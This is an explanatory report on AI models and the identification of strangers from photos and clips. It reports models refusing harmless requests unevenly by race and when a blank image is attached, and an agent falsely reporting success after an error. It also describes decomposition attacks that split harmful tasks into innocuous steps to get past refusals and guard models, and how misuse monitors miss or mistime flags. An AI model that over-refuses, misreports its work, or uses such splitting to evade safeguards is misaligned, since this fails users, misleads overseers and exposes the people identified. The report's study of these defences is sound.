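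Chatbots also refuse some requests about people the user already knows. *MMPB* (2025) gave GPT-4o a labelled reference photo and asked whether the same person appeared in another picture. GPT-4o answered "Unknown", and an explanation attributed to it cited safety rules rather than inability. A blind person might ask the same question to find out which colleague is in a photo. GPT-4o did compare faces when Sony and colleagues asked it to, so its refusals apparently depend on the wording or the setting.

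Other models refuse even to describe someone. In the *VISTA* tests, Qwen2-VL refused to describe 51% of the Asian people and 35% of the Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused to describe 65% of the Asian people and 54% of the Black people. The other four models refused in at most 2.2% of cases for any group. These uneven refusals make a model less useful for some groups and don't protect anyone's identity.

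Attaching a picture to a request can make a model more cautious. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sent open-weight models 1,319 harmless requests, with and without a blank image. With the image, the refusal rate rose from 40% to 74% for a small version of Qwen3-VL and from 4.5% to 15.6% for Gemma 3. Extra text raised Gemma's rate more, to 29.6%, so the picture was not the only trigger. Both models also refused more harmful requests with the image, which suggests that it made them more cautious in general but no better at judging what was dangerous.

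Claude's caution also limited its answers about places. It gave less location detail than people considered appropriate for 39% of Yang et al.'s photos, compared with 7% for GPT-5. It placed only 13% of the photos within 25 km of their true location, compared with 43% for GPT-5, partly because the researchers counted a refusal as a miss. In one of Yang et al.'s examples, a model withholds the location of a photo of the Paris casino in Las Vegas because a person is in the picture, although anyone who knows the casino could recognise it.

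Developers are trying to reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but this result covers requests in general, not photos of strangers. For locations, Yang et al. found that GPT-5 revealed too much 24.9% less often when they showed it three similar photos with the appropriate level of detail for each. Its answers also matched people's judgments more closely.

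## Tests of safeguards when the task is split into harmless steps

A chatbot that refuses to name a stranger in a video may still answer smaller questions that lead to the name. In a 2026 test of seven agents, splitting tasks in this way, known as decomposition, cut the refusal rates of six agents from about 90% to between 6% and 17%. The tasks were set in a simulated office, and nobody seems to have run the same test on identifying a stranger from a video.

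### Why judging each step separately fails

A model can base a refusal only on the input it receives. Tourists ask where a photo was taken, and customers ask which chain a logo belongs to. An angry viewer trying to find a stranger can ask the same questions in the same words. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about a street photo wants to track down a stranger. Refusing everyone would stop that person but turn away 9,999 people with ordinary reasons for asking, while answering everyone would help that person too.

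*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although none achieves it alone. Because the purpose shows only when someone looks at the requests together, a safeguard that checks one request at a time can judge each one correctly and still let the whole task through.

A user can also split the steps across different services. This works especially well for identification because chatbot developers restrict face recognition most tightly, and a viewer can search for the face elsewhere and give the chatbot only the resulting web pages, as in I-XRAY.

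Viewers of a viral clip can split the task without planning to. One might recognise the stranger's apron, another might ask a chatbot about the street, and a third might find a staff page. Each may be merely curious, and no company sees more than part of the search.

This argument is limited because some steps, such as asking who the person in a frame is, reveal the purpose by themselves. Whoever splits the task also has to know what to ask and be able to judge the answers, and one wrong answer can spoil every later step that depends on it. The argument therefore shows that refusals can't stop everyone, but experiments are needed to find out how many people they do stop.

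### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested task splitting with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, including stealing data and falsifying invoices. The agents worked in a simulated office with databases, code repositories, a chat service and file storage. Each agent received every task both as a single request and as a series of steps written by a language model, with about six steps on average. The researchers cleared the conversation after each step, so the agent saw the next one as a new request, as if it came from a different account.

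To check that the steps looked harmless, the researchers ran all 1,522 through three guard models, which label messages as safe or unsafe. The guard models received each step without the original task or the other steps, and labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. A person checked 150 steps and agreed with the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time, so the models weren't simply failing to detect obvious harm.

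A company could still make some use of the 3% of steps that were flagged. If these steps were spread evenly and the company stopped a task at the first flag, it would stop about 17% of six-step tasks (1 − 0.97⁶).

The next table shows how the agents responded. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its steps. A task counts as completed only if the agent met every condition the researchers set for the harmful outcome.

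| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks more than twice as often as the smaller models from the same companies. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers ran each larger model only once. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 17% of split tasks, which is only about 3% of the individual steps if its refusals were spread evenly. The two larger models also completed fewer split tasks than the smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to overthinking.

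When agents failed to complete a split task, the cause was usually a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures. In one task that required getting information from several employees in turn, the agent misread one reply, used the wrong value from then on, and reported success throughout. In an attempt to identify a stranger, a similar mistake about which branch the person works at could lead to the wrong worker without later answers revealing the error.

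### How far the result applies to identifying people

One of DecompBench's eight task categories, personal targeting and harassment, includes doxxing employees and identifying a whistleblower. It accounts for 13 of the 101 handwritten templates behind the tasks and somewhere between 15 and 33 of the 253 tasks. Splitting the tasks reduced refusals for all seven agents in this category, as it did in the other seven.

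But none of these tasks starts from a picture of a stranger. The agents search an employer's own systems, which already hold the staff records, whereas someone with a viral clip has to search the open web, which may contain nothing about the person.

The result on refusals therefore applies better to identifying strangers than the result on completion. A request to locate a photo looks more innocent than a request to change a company's database, and Yang et al. found that models often answer it without any splitting. The completion rates of 32% to 68% are very weak evidence of how often someone could find a person's name from a clip.

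People who want to identify someone may also have less reason to split the task than people who wanted the office tasks done. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the unsplit office tasks to a small open-weight model modified not to refuse. It refused none of them but completed none, so anyone who wanted these tasks done needed a stronger model that would normally refuse. A viewer who wants to link details in pictures could often give the whole task to an open-weight model such as Qwen3-VL, which did well in the test by Sun and colleagues and almost never refused.

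### Reading the whole conversation

When a task's harmful purpose is clear only from all its steps together, a safeguard could read them together. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors, which are models that read an exchange between a user and an agent and score how suspicious it looks. They used 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones, such as an email scam to steal passwords. The harmful tasks were split into a median of seven requests.

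The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. Within that limit, a monitor that read everything up to the latest message flagged 96% of the harmful ones, and a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message flagged 78%. In DecompBench, guard models found almost every step harmless. The results may differ because the second monitor read the agent's messages, which can reveal more than the user's request, and because the tasks were different. How well a safeguard works evidently depends on how well the steps hide the purpose.

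A false alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a popular chatbot. Suppose a million conversations about photos include 1,000 in which someone is trying to find a stranger. The better monitor would catch about 960 of those and flag up to 99,900 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags could be wrong. A company could raise the threshold for flagging, but the monitor would miss more of the harmful conversations.

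Timing was a bigger weakness. Pramod and colleagues also measured how often a monitor first flagged the agent after its first harmful act but before it achieved the goal. Most monitors did this in only 14% to 50% of the harmful tasks, and when they failed, it was nearly always because they flagged too early. When the task is identifying someone, an early flag might interrupt an ordinary question about a street. A late flag would not help, because the viewer would already have seen the name.

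Most monitors that judged the agent's actions also raised an alarm 28% to 48% of the time in conversations where the agent refused as soon as the task became harmful. The researchers count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. For identification, such an alarm might be useful, since a person who has just been refused a stranger's name may try again in smaller steps.

These results come from artificial conversations in which one model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools. Real users may be vaguer or change the subject halfway through, so the monitors might do worse on real conversations.

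### Following one user across conversations

A user can avoid a monitor that reads only one conversation at a time by starting another. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a monitor that follows each user across conversations. The monitor keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, and a model reads them together to decide whether the user is harmful. The test used questions about biology and cybersecurity.

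The researchers measured how well the monitor distinguished harmful users from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model the researchers had trained for this task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

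That is a serious weakness for identification, because a person who asks about one shop worker may send only three relevant requests among a month's questions about recipes and homework.

The method also requires the company to trace all of a user's requests to one account. It fails if the user has several accounts or uses several companies' models, and it can't detect a face search that takes place elsewhere. Companies could share records of suspicious users to close some of these gaps, but they would then be collecting profiles of their own customers.

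### A rule about the result

Another option is to change the rule so that it forbids naming a private person from any combination of clues, including clothes, signs and web pages. In the 2026 pilot study of Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes worked out a likely name from context after refusing to identify the face. The study covered only five public figures and had no control group.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* provides the best test of such a rule, although it used tables of data instead of pictures. Each case had two ten-record tables, one of which was anonymised, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers ran the cases with and without an instruction to protect privacy and not link people across the tables. The results below are for requests in which the user named a person and asked the model to find their anonymised record.

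| Model | Person linked, no instruction | Person linked, with instruction | Task completed, no instruction | Task completed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |

The instruction stopped nearly all the linking by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It made GPT-5 only slightly less useful, but Claude 4.5 also began refusing legitimate comparisons between the tables. GPT-5's result suggests that a strict rule need not make a model much less useful. However, each percentage is based on only 60 cases.

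The instruction also helped when nobody had asked for an identification. When asked to do an ordinary analysis, such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 77% of cases without the instruction and 7% with it. A rule about the result can therefore protect people even when the user doesn't intend to identify anyone, which a rule about suspicious requests would not do.

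Splitting the task into steps weakens this rule too, because a model can detect that it is linking two pieces of information only if it has both. In these tests, the researchers put both tables into one conversation. If a viewer instead gets the shop from one chatbot and a list of employees from another, the viewer makes the link without either chatbot having both pieces.

Deciding which results the rule should cover is also hard. If it banned only names, a viewer could still ask for the shop's address. A ban on locating workplaces would cover that request, but it would also affect journalists who verify videos. Letting the model name only the city would be a compromise, but it would protect the shop worker only if the chain had many branches there.

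### Limits on searching

In Wen and Li's interviews, web search improved identification so much that restricting it could be effective. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* proposes that platforms limit how fast programs can collect users' data, and that model developers watch for attempts to identify people. The researchers did not test either measure. They doubt that developers could detect such attempts, because the researchers' method consisted of tasks people give models every day.

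A limit on the number of searches could stop someone from identifying everyone in a station, but it would do little to stop a viewer who wants only one name. A limit based on purpose would be more precise, but the chatbot may not be able to infer the purpose from the search. A job applicant and an angry customer may both search for the manager of a particular shop. If the chatbot refuses, either of them can use an ordinary search engine, though the customer would have to read the results without the chatbot's help.

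### Stopping people who give up easily

Refusals could be worthwhile even if determined people get around them. Six of the seven DecompBench agents refused at least 88% of the unsplit tasks, so a model can stop many people who ask directly for what they want. Someone who is briefly angry may not think of splitting the task. No published study seems to have measured how many people give up after a refusal.

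The value of such a delay depends on how many people are looking. Suppose 99% of them give up after a refusal. If one annoyed customer is looking for the shop worker, the refusal will almost certainly be enough. If 10,000 viewers want the worker's name, about 100 will keep trying, and only one has to find it and post it. Refusals are therefore likely to help people in private disputes more than people in viral videos. A delay may still help in a viral case if the audience loses interest before anyone finds the name.

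Splitting a task may also take less skill than it seems to. In DecompBench, a language model wrote the steps after seeing only the task and a description of the office systems. If chatbots or ready-made tools write the steps for casual users, lack of skill will be less of an obstacle for them.

### Tests on identification itself

The closest experiment to a split identification task used text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) started with the 125 interviews with scientists in a set Anthropic had published, 24 of which mentioned the scientist's published work. Li split the search into tasks that looked harmless and traced six of the 24 interviews to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the candidates.

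Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li checked the matches by hand, comparing details such as methods, dates and the make-up of the team, but had no list of true names to confirm them. Li also reports that ordinary chatbots with web search worked about as well as a program written for the purpose, but gives no figures for the chatbots.

Li concludes that splitting the task can get around safeguards, but did not measure how often the models refused when given the whole task. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* drew on the same set of interviews without splitting the task. Its agent gave the right name for nine of 33 scientists, in the researchers' judgment, and a wrong one for two. For the other 22, it either refused or found nobody. Its success rate was 27%, compared with 25% in Li's study. The two studies used different agents and selected different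 interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that splitting was necessary.

In tests with pictures, most of the models Sun and colleagues studied rarely refused to link details to an invented person. GPT-5 refused far more often than the others, although it refused only 9% of the split tasks in DecompBench. It probably refused the linking questions because many of them openly involved medical reports or identity documents, so they did not look harmless. A cautious model may therefore still refuse the final step of linking a face to a name, but a viewer with a staff page open can compare the photos without a model.

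No published test seems to have confirmed that a model refuses to name volunteers in videos and then measured how often separate steps lead to the right name. The claim that splitting the task would defeat refusals in such a test is an inference, mainly from office tasks. The inference is strong for the location, which most models reveal when asked directly, and weaker for the final link to a named person. The results for monitors come from scams, biology and cybersecurity, where the individual steps probably look more suspicious than a question about a street or an apron. Monitors would therefore probably catch fewer attempts to identify a stranger, or raise more false alarms.

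## Protections that do not depend on refusal

Some protections could help the person in a viral clip even if no chatbot refused to identify them. The poster can alter the picture, a developer can make a model's answers less precise, a face search engine can remove the person from its results, and a platform can remove posts that name them. Altering the picture has worked best in tests, but it has to be done before the video goes online, and the person filmed usually isn't the one posting it.

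### Altering the picture

Planting false clues in a photo hides where it was taken much better than erasing the signs in it. Shi and colleagues built a tool called GeoShift for people who want to protect their own photos. A model first picks a false location with a similar climate, landscape and density of buildings. An image editor then changes a few small details to fit that place. In a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego, the tool changed the ship's name and two other pieces of text, replaced the American flag with an Australian one, and added a faint "Sydney" watermark. The model trying to locate the photo then placed it in Sydney.

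The table shows how many of the researchers' 525 outdoor photos two models could locate before and after such edits.

| Model that planned the edits | Gemini 3 Flash, within 1 km | Gemini 3 Flash, within 25 km | GPT-5-mini, within 1 km | GPT-5-mini, within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 25.7% | 58.5% | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.3% | 25.7% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 9.1% |

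When Gemini planned the edits, its own median error in locating the photos rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. Simply removing the revealing details was much less effective. GPT-5-mini still placed 44.0% of those photos within 25 km, probably because the plants, climate and building style were still visible.

Edits planned by Gemini or Qwen also misled GPT-5-mini, so the protection carried over from one model to another. Other researchers have tried adding faint noise to a photo to confuse a model, but Shi and colleagues point out that noise designed for one model may not work on another. A changed street sign should mislead any model that reads it. However, both models in the test were small and used the same method to locate photos, and a stronger model might notice more of the fakes. In 65% of the cases where the model still located an edited photo precisely, it had spotted clues that contradicted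 each other. In the other 35%, the scene was too distinctive to disguise with small changes.

A searcher who knows about the tool can also ask a model for several possible locations. With three guesses, Gemini came within 1 km on 9.0% of the edited photos and GPT-5-mini on 5.1%. Compressing or resizing the photos, as social media platforms often do, did not weaken the protection.

Image quality depended on which model planned the edits. Photos edited to Gemini's plans stayed close to the originals, while those edited to Qwen's had roughly 26 times as much squared error per pixel, judging by the average scores. Qwen can run on the user's own computer, so a person who chooses it for privacy gets a worse picture and weaker protection. With either model, an online editor made the changes, so the photo still left the computer.

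Nobody seems to have tested GeoShift on video. It took 36 to 55 seconds and cost 3 to 6 cents per photo, so editing each of the 1,200 frames in a forty-second clip separately would take at least 12 hours and cost about $40 to $80. The edits would probably differ from frame to frame, which would reveal the editing. Software designed for video could avoid these differences by making each change once and tracking it through the clip.

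False clues can also harm other people. A viewer who believes them may go looking for the shop worker in a real shop in another city. They would also mislead journalists who check where a video was filmed. TikTok's rules in early 2026 required a label on realistic scenes with significant edits that could confuse viewers, and such a label would warn a searcher not to trust the signs.

### Notices and replaced faces

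Zhang and colleagues tested four simpler defences on OpenAI's o3. The most effective was a visible notice on the photo prohibiting geolocation. With the notice, o3 answered "unknown" for 94% of photos, up from 33%, and placed 4% in the right city, down from 27%. GEO-Detective, the researchers' agent, answered "unknown" for 84%, up from 21%.

This defence still depends on the model refusing. The notice leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so it offers no protection if the model ignores it or someone crops it out. The notice also spoils the photo, and the researchers call for defences that don't.

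Adding a false place name to the picture reduced o3's accuracy at naming the country from 50% to 39% but left its accuracy at naming the city at 27%. The model also answered "unknown" less often, so wrong countries rose from about 17% of answers to 46%. Small visual symbols meant to disrupt the model had little effect on accuracy. Changing the location data stored in the file also had little effect, because o3 was working from the picture.

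Someone who wants to protect a face or a name badge can replace it instead of blurring it, because blurring often leaves enough to recognise. *Seeing Without Exposing* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a method that generates a different face or different text in a marked area and keeps the rest of the scene. On pictures containing private text, its combined score for privacy and image quality was 10.4% better than the best alternative's. The tests measured whether software could still read the text or match the face, and did not include viewers who knew the person. A colleague might still recognise a shop worker from the apron, the voice and the shop.

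All these methods work only if the person posting the video cooperates. A bystander who films an argument to embarrass the worker has no reason to disguise the shop. Someone who hasn't thought about the risk might respond to a warning, and Shi and colleagues suggest an app that flags risky photos before people share them. Editing the original doesn't help once an unaltered copy has spread.

### Making the answer less precise

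A developer can protect people in a photo no matter who posted it, because it controls the model's answers. But it is difficult to decide how much detail each photo warrants. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, can help with this decision. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a fact reaches people in a way that fits the setting, so no fact is simply private or public. A shop worker wears a name badge so that customers can read it, but the same name under a clip with ten million views reaches people who have no dealings with the shop.

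In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to four small open-weight models. They used Yang et al.'s photos and the level of detail people had chosen for each one: the exact place, the city or country, or less than that. A model should therefore give the exact location of a famous landmark but only a very rough location for a private home.

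Just before a model starts to answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues found that a simple formula applied to this list predicted the level people had chosen for 54% to 59% of the photos. The models' answers matched that level for only 28% to 47%. The internal states therefore contained some information about the setting that the answers did not reflect.

The method uses this information in two steps. It first turns the model's internal state into a single score, and two cut-offs divide the scores into the three levels. Then, as the model writes, the method adds a fixed set of numbers to the internal state to push the answer towards less or more detail, except at the middle level, where it leaves the internal state unchanged.

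The next table shows how often each model gave too much or too little detail on 243 test photos. It excludes answers that fitted none of the levels.

| Model | Too much, before | Too much, after | Too little, before | Too little, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) | 23% | 17% | 37% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | 44% | 31% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion) | 41% | 28% | 21% | 18% |
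| InstructBLIP (7 billion) | 26% | 19% | 41% | 27% |

Both kinds of error became less common for three of the four models, whereas simply making a model more cautious reduces one kind but increases the other. On tests of general questions about pictures, the models lost less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 cases. Qwen3.5 and Llama gave more suitable answers after retraining than with this method, but retraining cut InstructBLIP's score on one general test from 76% to 44%.

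The protection is still weak for the photos that need it most. When people wanted a photo's location withheld, models using the method still gave at least a country 33% to 54% of the time, down from 54% to 84%. They did so 46% to 75% of the time for DoxBench photos of homes and their surroundings. Naming a country does little harm by itself, and these figures don't show how often the models gave a street.

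The method also made disclosure worse when users kept asking Qwen2.5-VL for more detail. The model revealed too much for 56% of the photos with the method, compared with 31% without it. The researchers then lowered the 56% to 33% by adjusting the method's first step using examples of such requests.

A frame from the shop worker's clip would be a difficult case for the method. For DoxBench, Chen and colleagues decided that a model should name only the city when a photo shows someone in a public place. At this middle level, the method does not change the answer, so a model that would have named the street still will. The method also does not reliably distinguish this level from the other two. If it classified the shop as a public landmark, it would push the model to give more detail.

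A developer that runs its own model could build in something like this method without the person filmed having to do anything, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. A coarser answer also does not protect the person filmed from a viewer who already knows the street or finds the face through a search engine.

### Opting out of face search

PimEyes lets people ask to have their faces excluded from its search results. This could protect someone regardless of who posted the video, but only if they know about PimEyes and opt out before anyone runs a search. Few people take this precaution against being filmed by a stranger.

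To make the request, people must also give more personal data to a company they may distrust. CPO Magazine reports that the free form requires a photo, and that the site steers people towards a plan costing about $90 to $300 a month. According to DeleteMe's *Is PimEyes Safe*, people must also provide government identification. DeleteMe sells removal services, so it benefits from making the free route sound burdensome. Still, requiring some proof is reasonable, since otherwise anyone could request someone else's removal.

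An opt-out may fail even after someone completes it. Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site* describes a woman who was trying to remove explicit photos of herself. In April 2022 PimEyes told her by email that it had removed her results, but a later search by The New York Times still found the photos. The owner had pointed to the opt-out and a free deletion tool as ways for people to control their results. One case doesn't show how often opt-outs fail, and no published test seems to have measured this.

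A face search engine presumably has to match faces to know which results to hide when someone opts out, so it will probably miss that person sometimes or hide someone else. DeleteMe warns that a newly uploaded photo can bring someone back into the results. Opting out also leaves the photos on the original websites, where other search engines can find them.

PimEyes could exclude whole groups of people without waiting for requests, and it states in its privacy policy that it offers no services in Illinois or for Illinois residents. But the Cook County State's Attorney (2024), the prosecutor for the county that includes Chicago, reports that staff could use the site from a computer and a phone in Illinois. In April 2023 they searched for four residents, including one private citizen, and found photos of all four. The office advised people to opt out themselves, which leaves the work to the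 people with the least control over the search engine.

Removing a person's address after someone has found their name is also difficult. In *Data Defense*, Consumer Reports tested services that ask people-search websites to delete personal details. The services removed some information, but every participant still appeared on some of the 13 websites four months later (Schneier, 2024, *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective*).

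### Platform rules on doxxing

A platform can remove a post that names the shop worker even if the name came from a face search engine or a former classmate. Whether it does depends on how its rules define private information. In September 2023, TikTok first said that the face search account broke no rule by using public information, an argument that is inconsistent with contextual integrity.

TikTok's later rules partly abandon that argument. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) includes the version that applied until 24 September 2026. Those rules ban sharing home addresses, identity numbers, and login and payment details, even if the person has already posted them. TikTok may also remove contact details, medical information and a person's image or voice if someone shares them without consent and they are likely to cause distress, but it generally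 needs more context first.

Neither list mentions a name or an employer, although the second is only a list of examples. So a post giving the worker's home address would clearly break the rules, but one giving their name and workplace might not. The worker might do better to report the clip itself, because it shows their face. TikTok replaced these rules in September 2026. ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines* lists privacy violations among the content the new version covers.

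TikTok also treats doxxing as harassment, but one page of its rules for advertisers, *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying*, defines it as publishing or threatening to publish personal information "with malicious intent", which TikTok judges from signs such as captions and hashtags. A cheerful post is less likely to meet that definition than an angry one. The face search account set many of its videos to Taylor Swift songs and presented the searches as entertainment, but the people it named were just as exposed.

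Meta's *Privacy Violations* policy has a similar gap. It bans posting or asking for private home addresses, and usually bans posting contact details that the person hasn't made public. Its examples don't include names or employers, and a shop's address is not a private home address. Meta may remove a video reported by an adult who appears in it, but only if that person is outside the United States and may have a legal right to removal. A shop worker in Chicago therefore couldn't use this rule to get the clip taken down.

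After the account's owner deleted its videos, 404 Media suggested that journalists, civil society and users might have to set the norm against exposing strangers, because platforms might not.

Platforms could act earlier than any of them, since their software checks each post before anyone sees it. TikTok may also send videos with many views to human moderators for another look. A moderator could quickly recognise a home address as a violation. But if the post gave only the worker's name and shop, the moderator would have to judge whether the poster meant harm or whether the worker was likely to be harmed.
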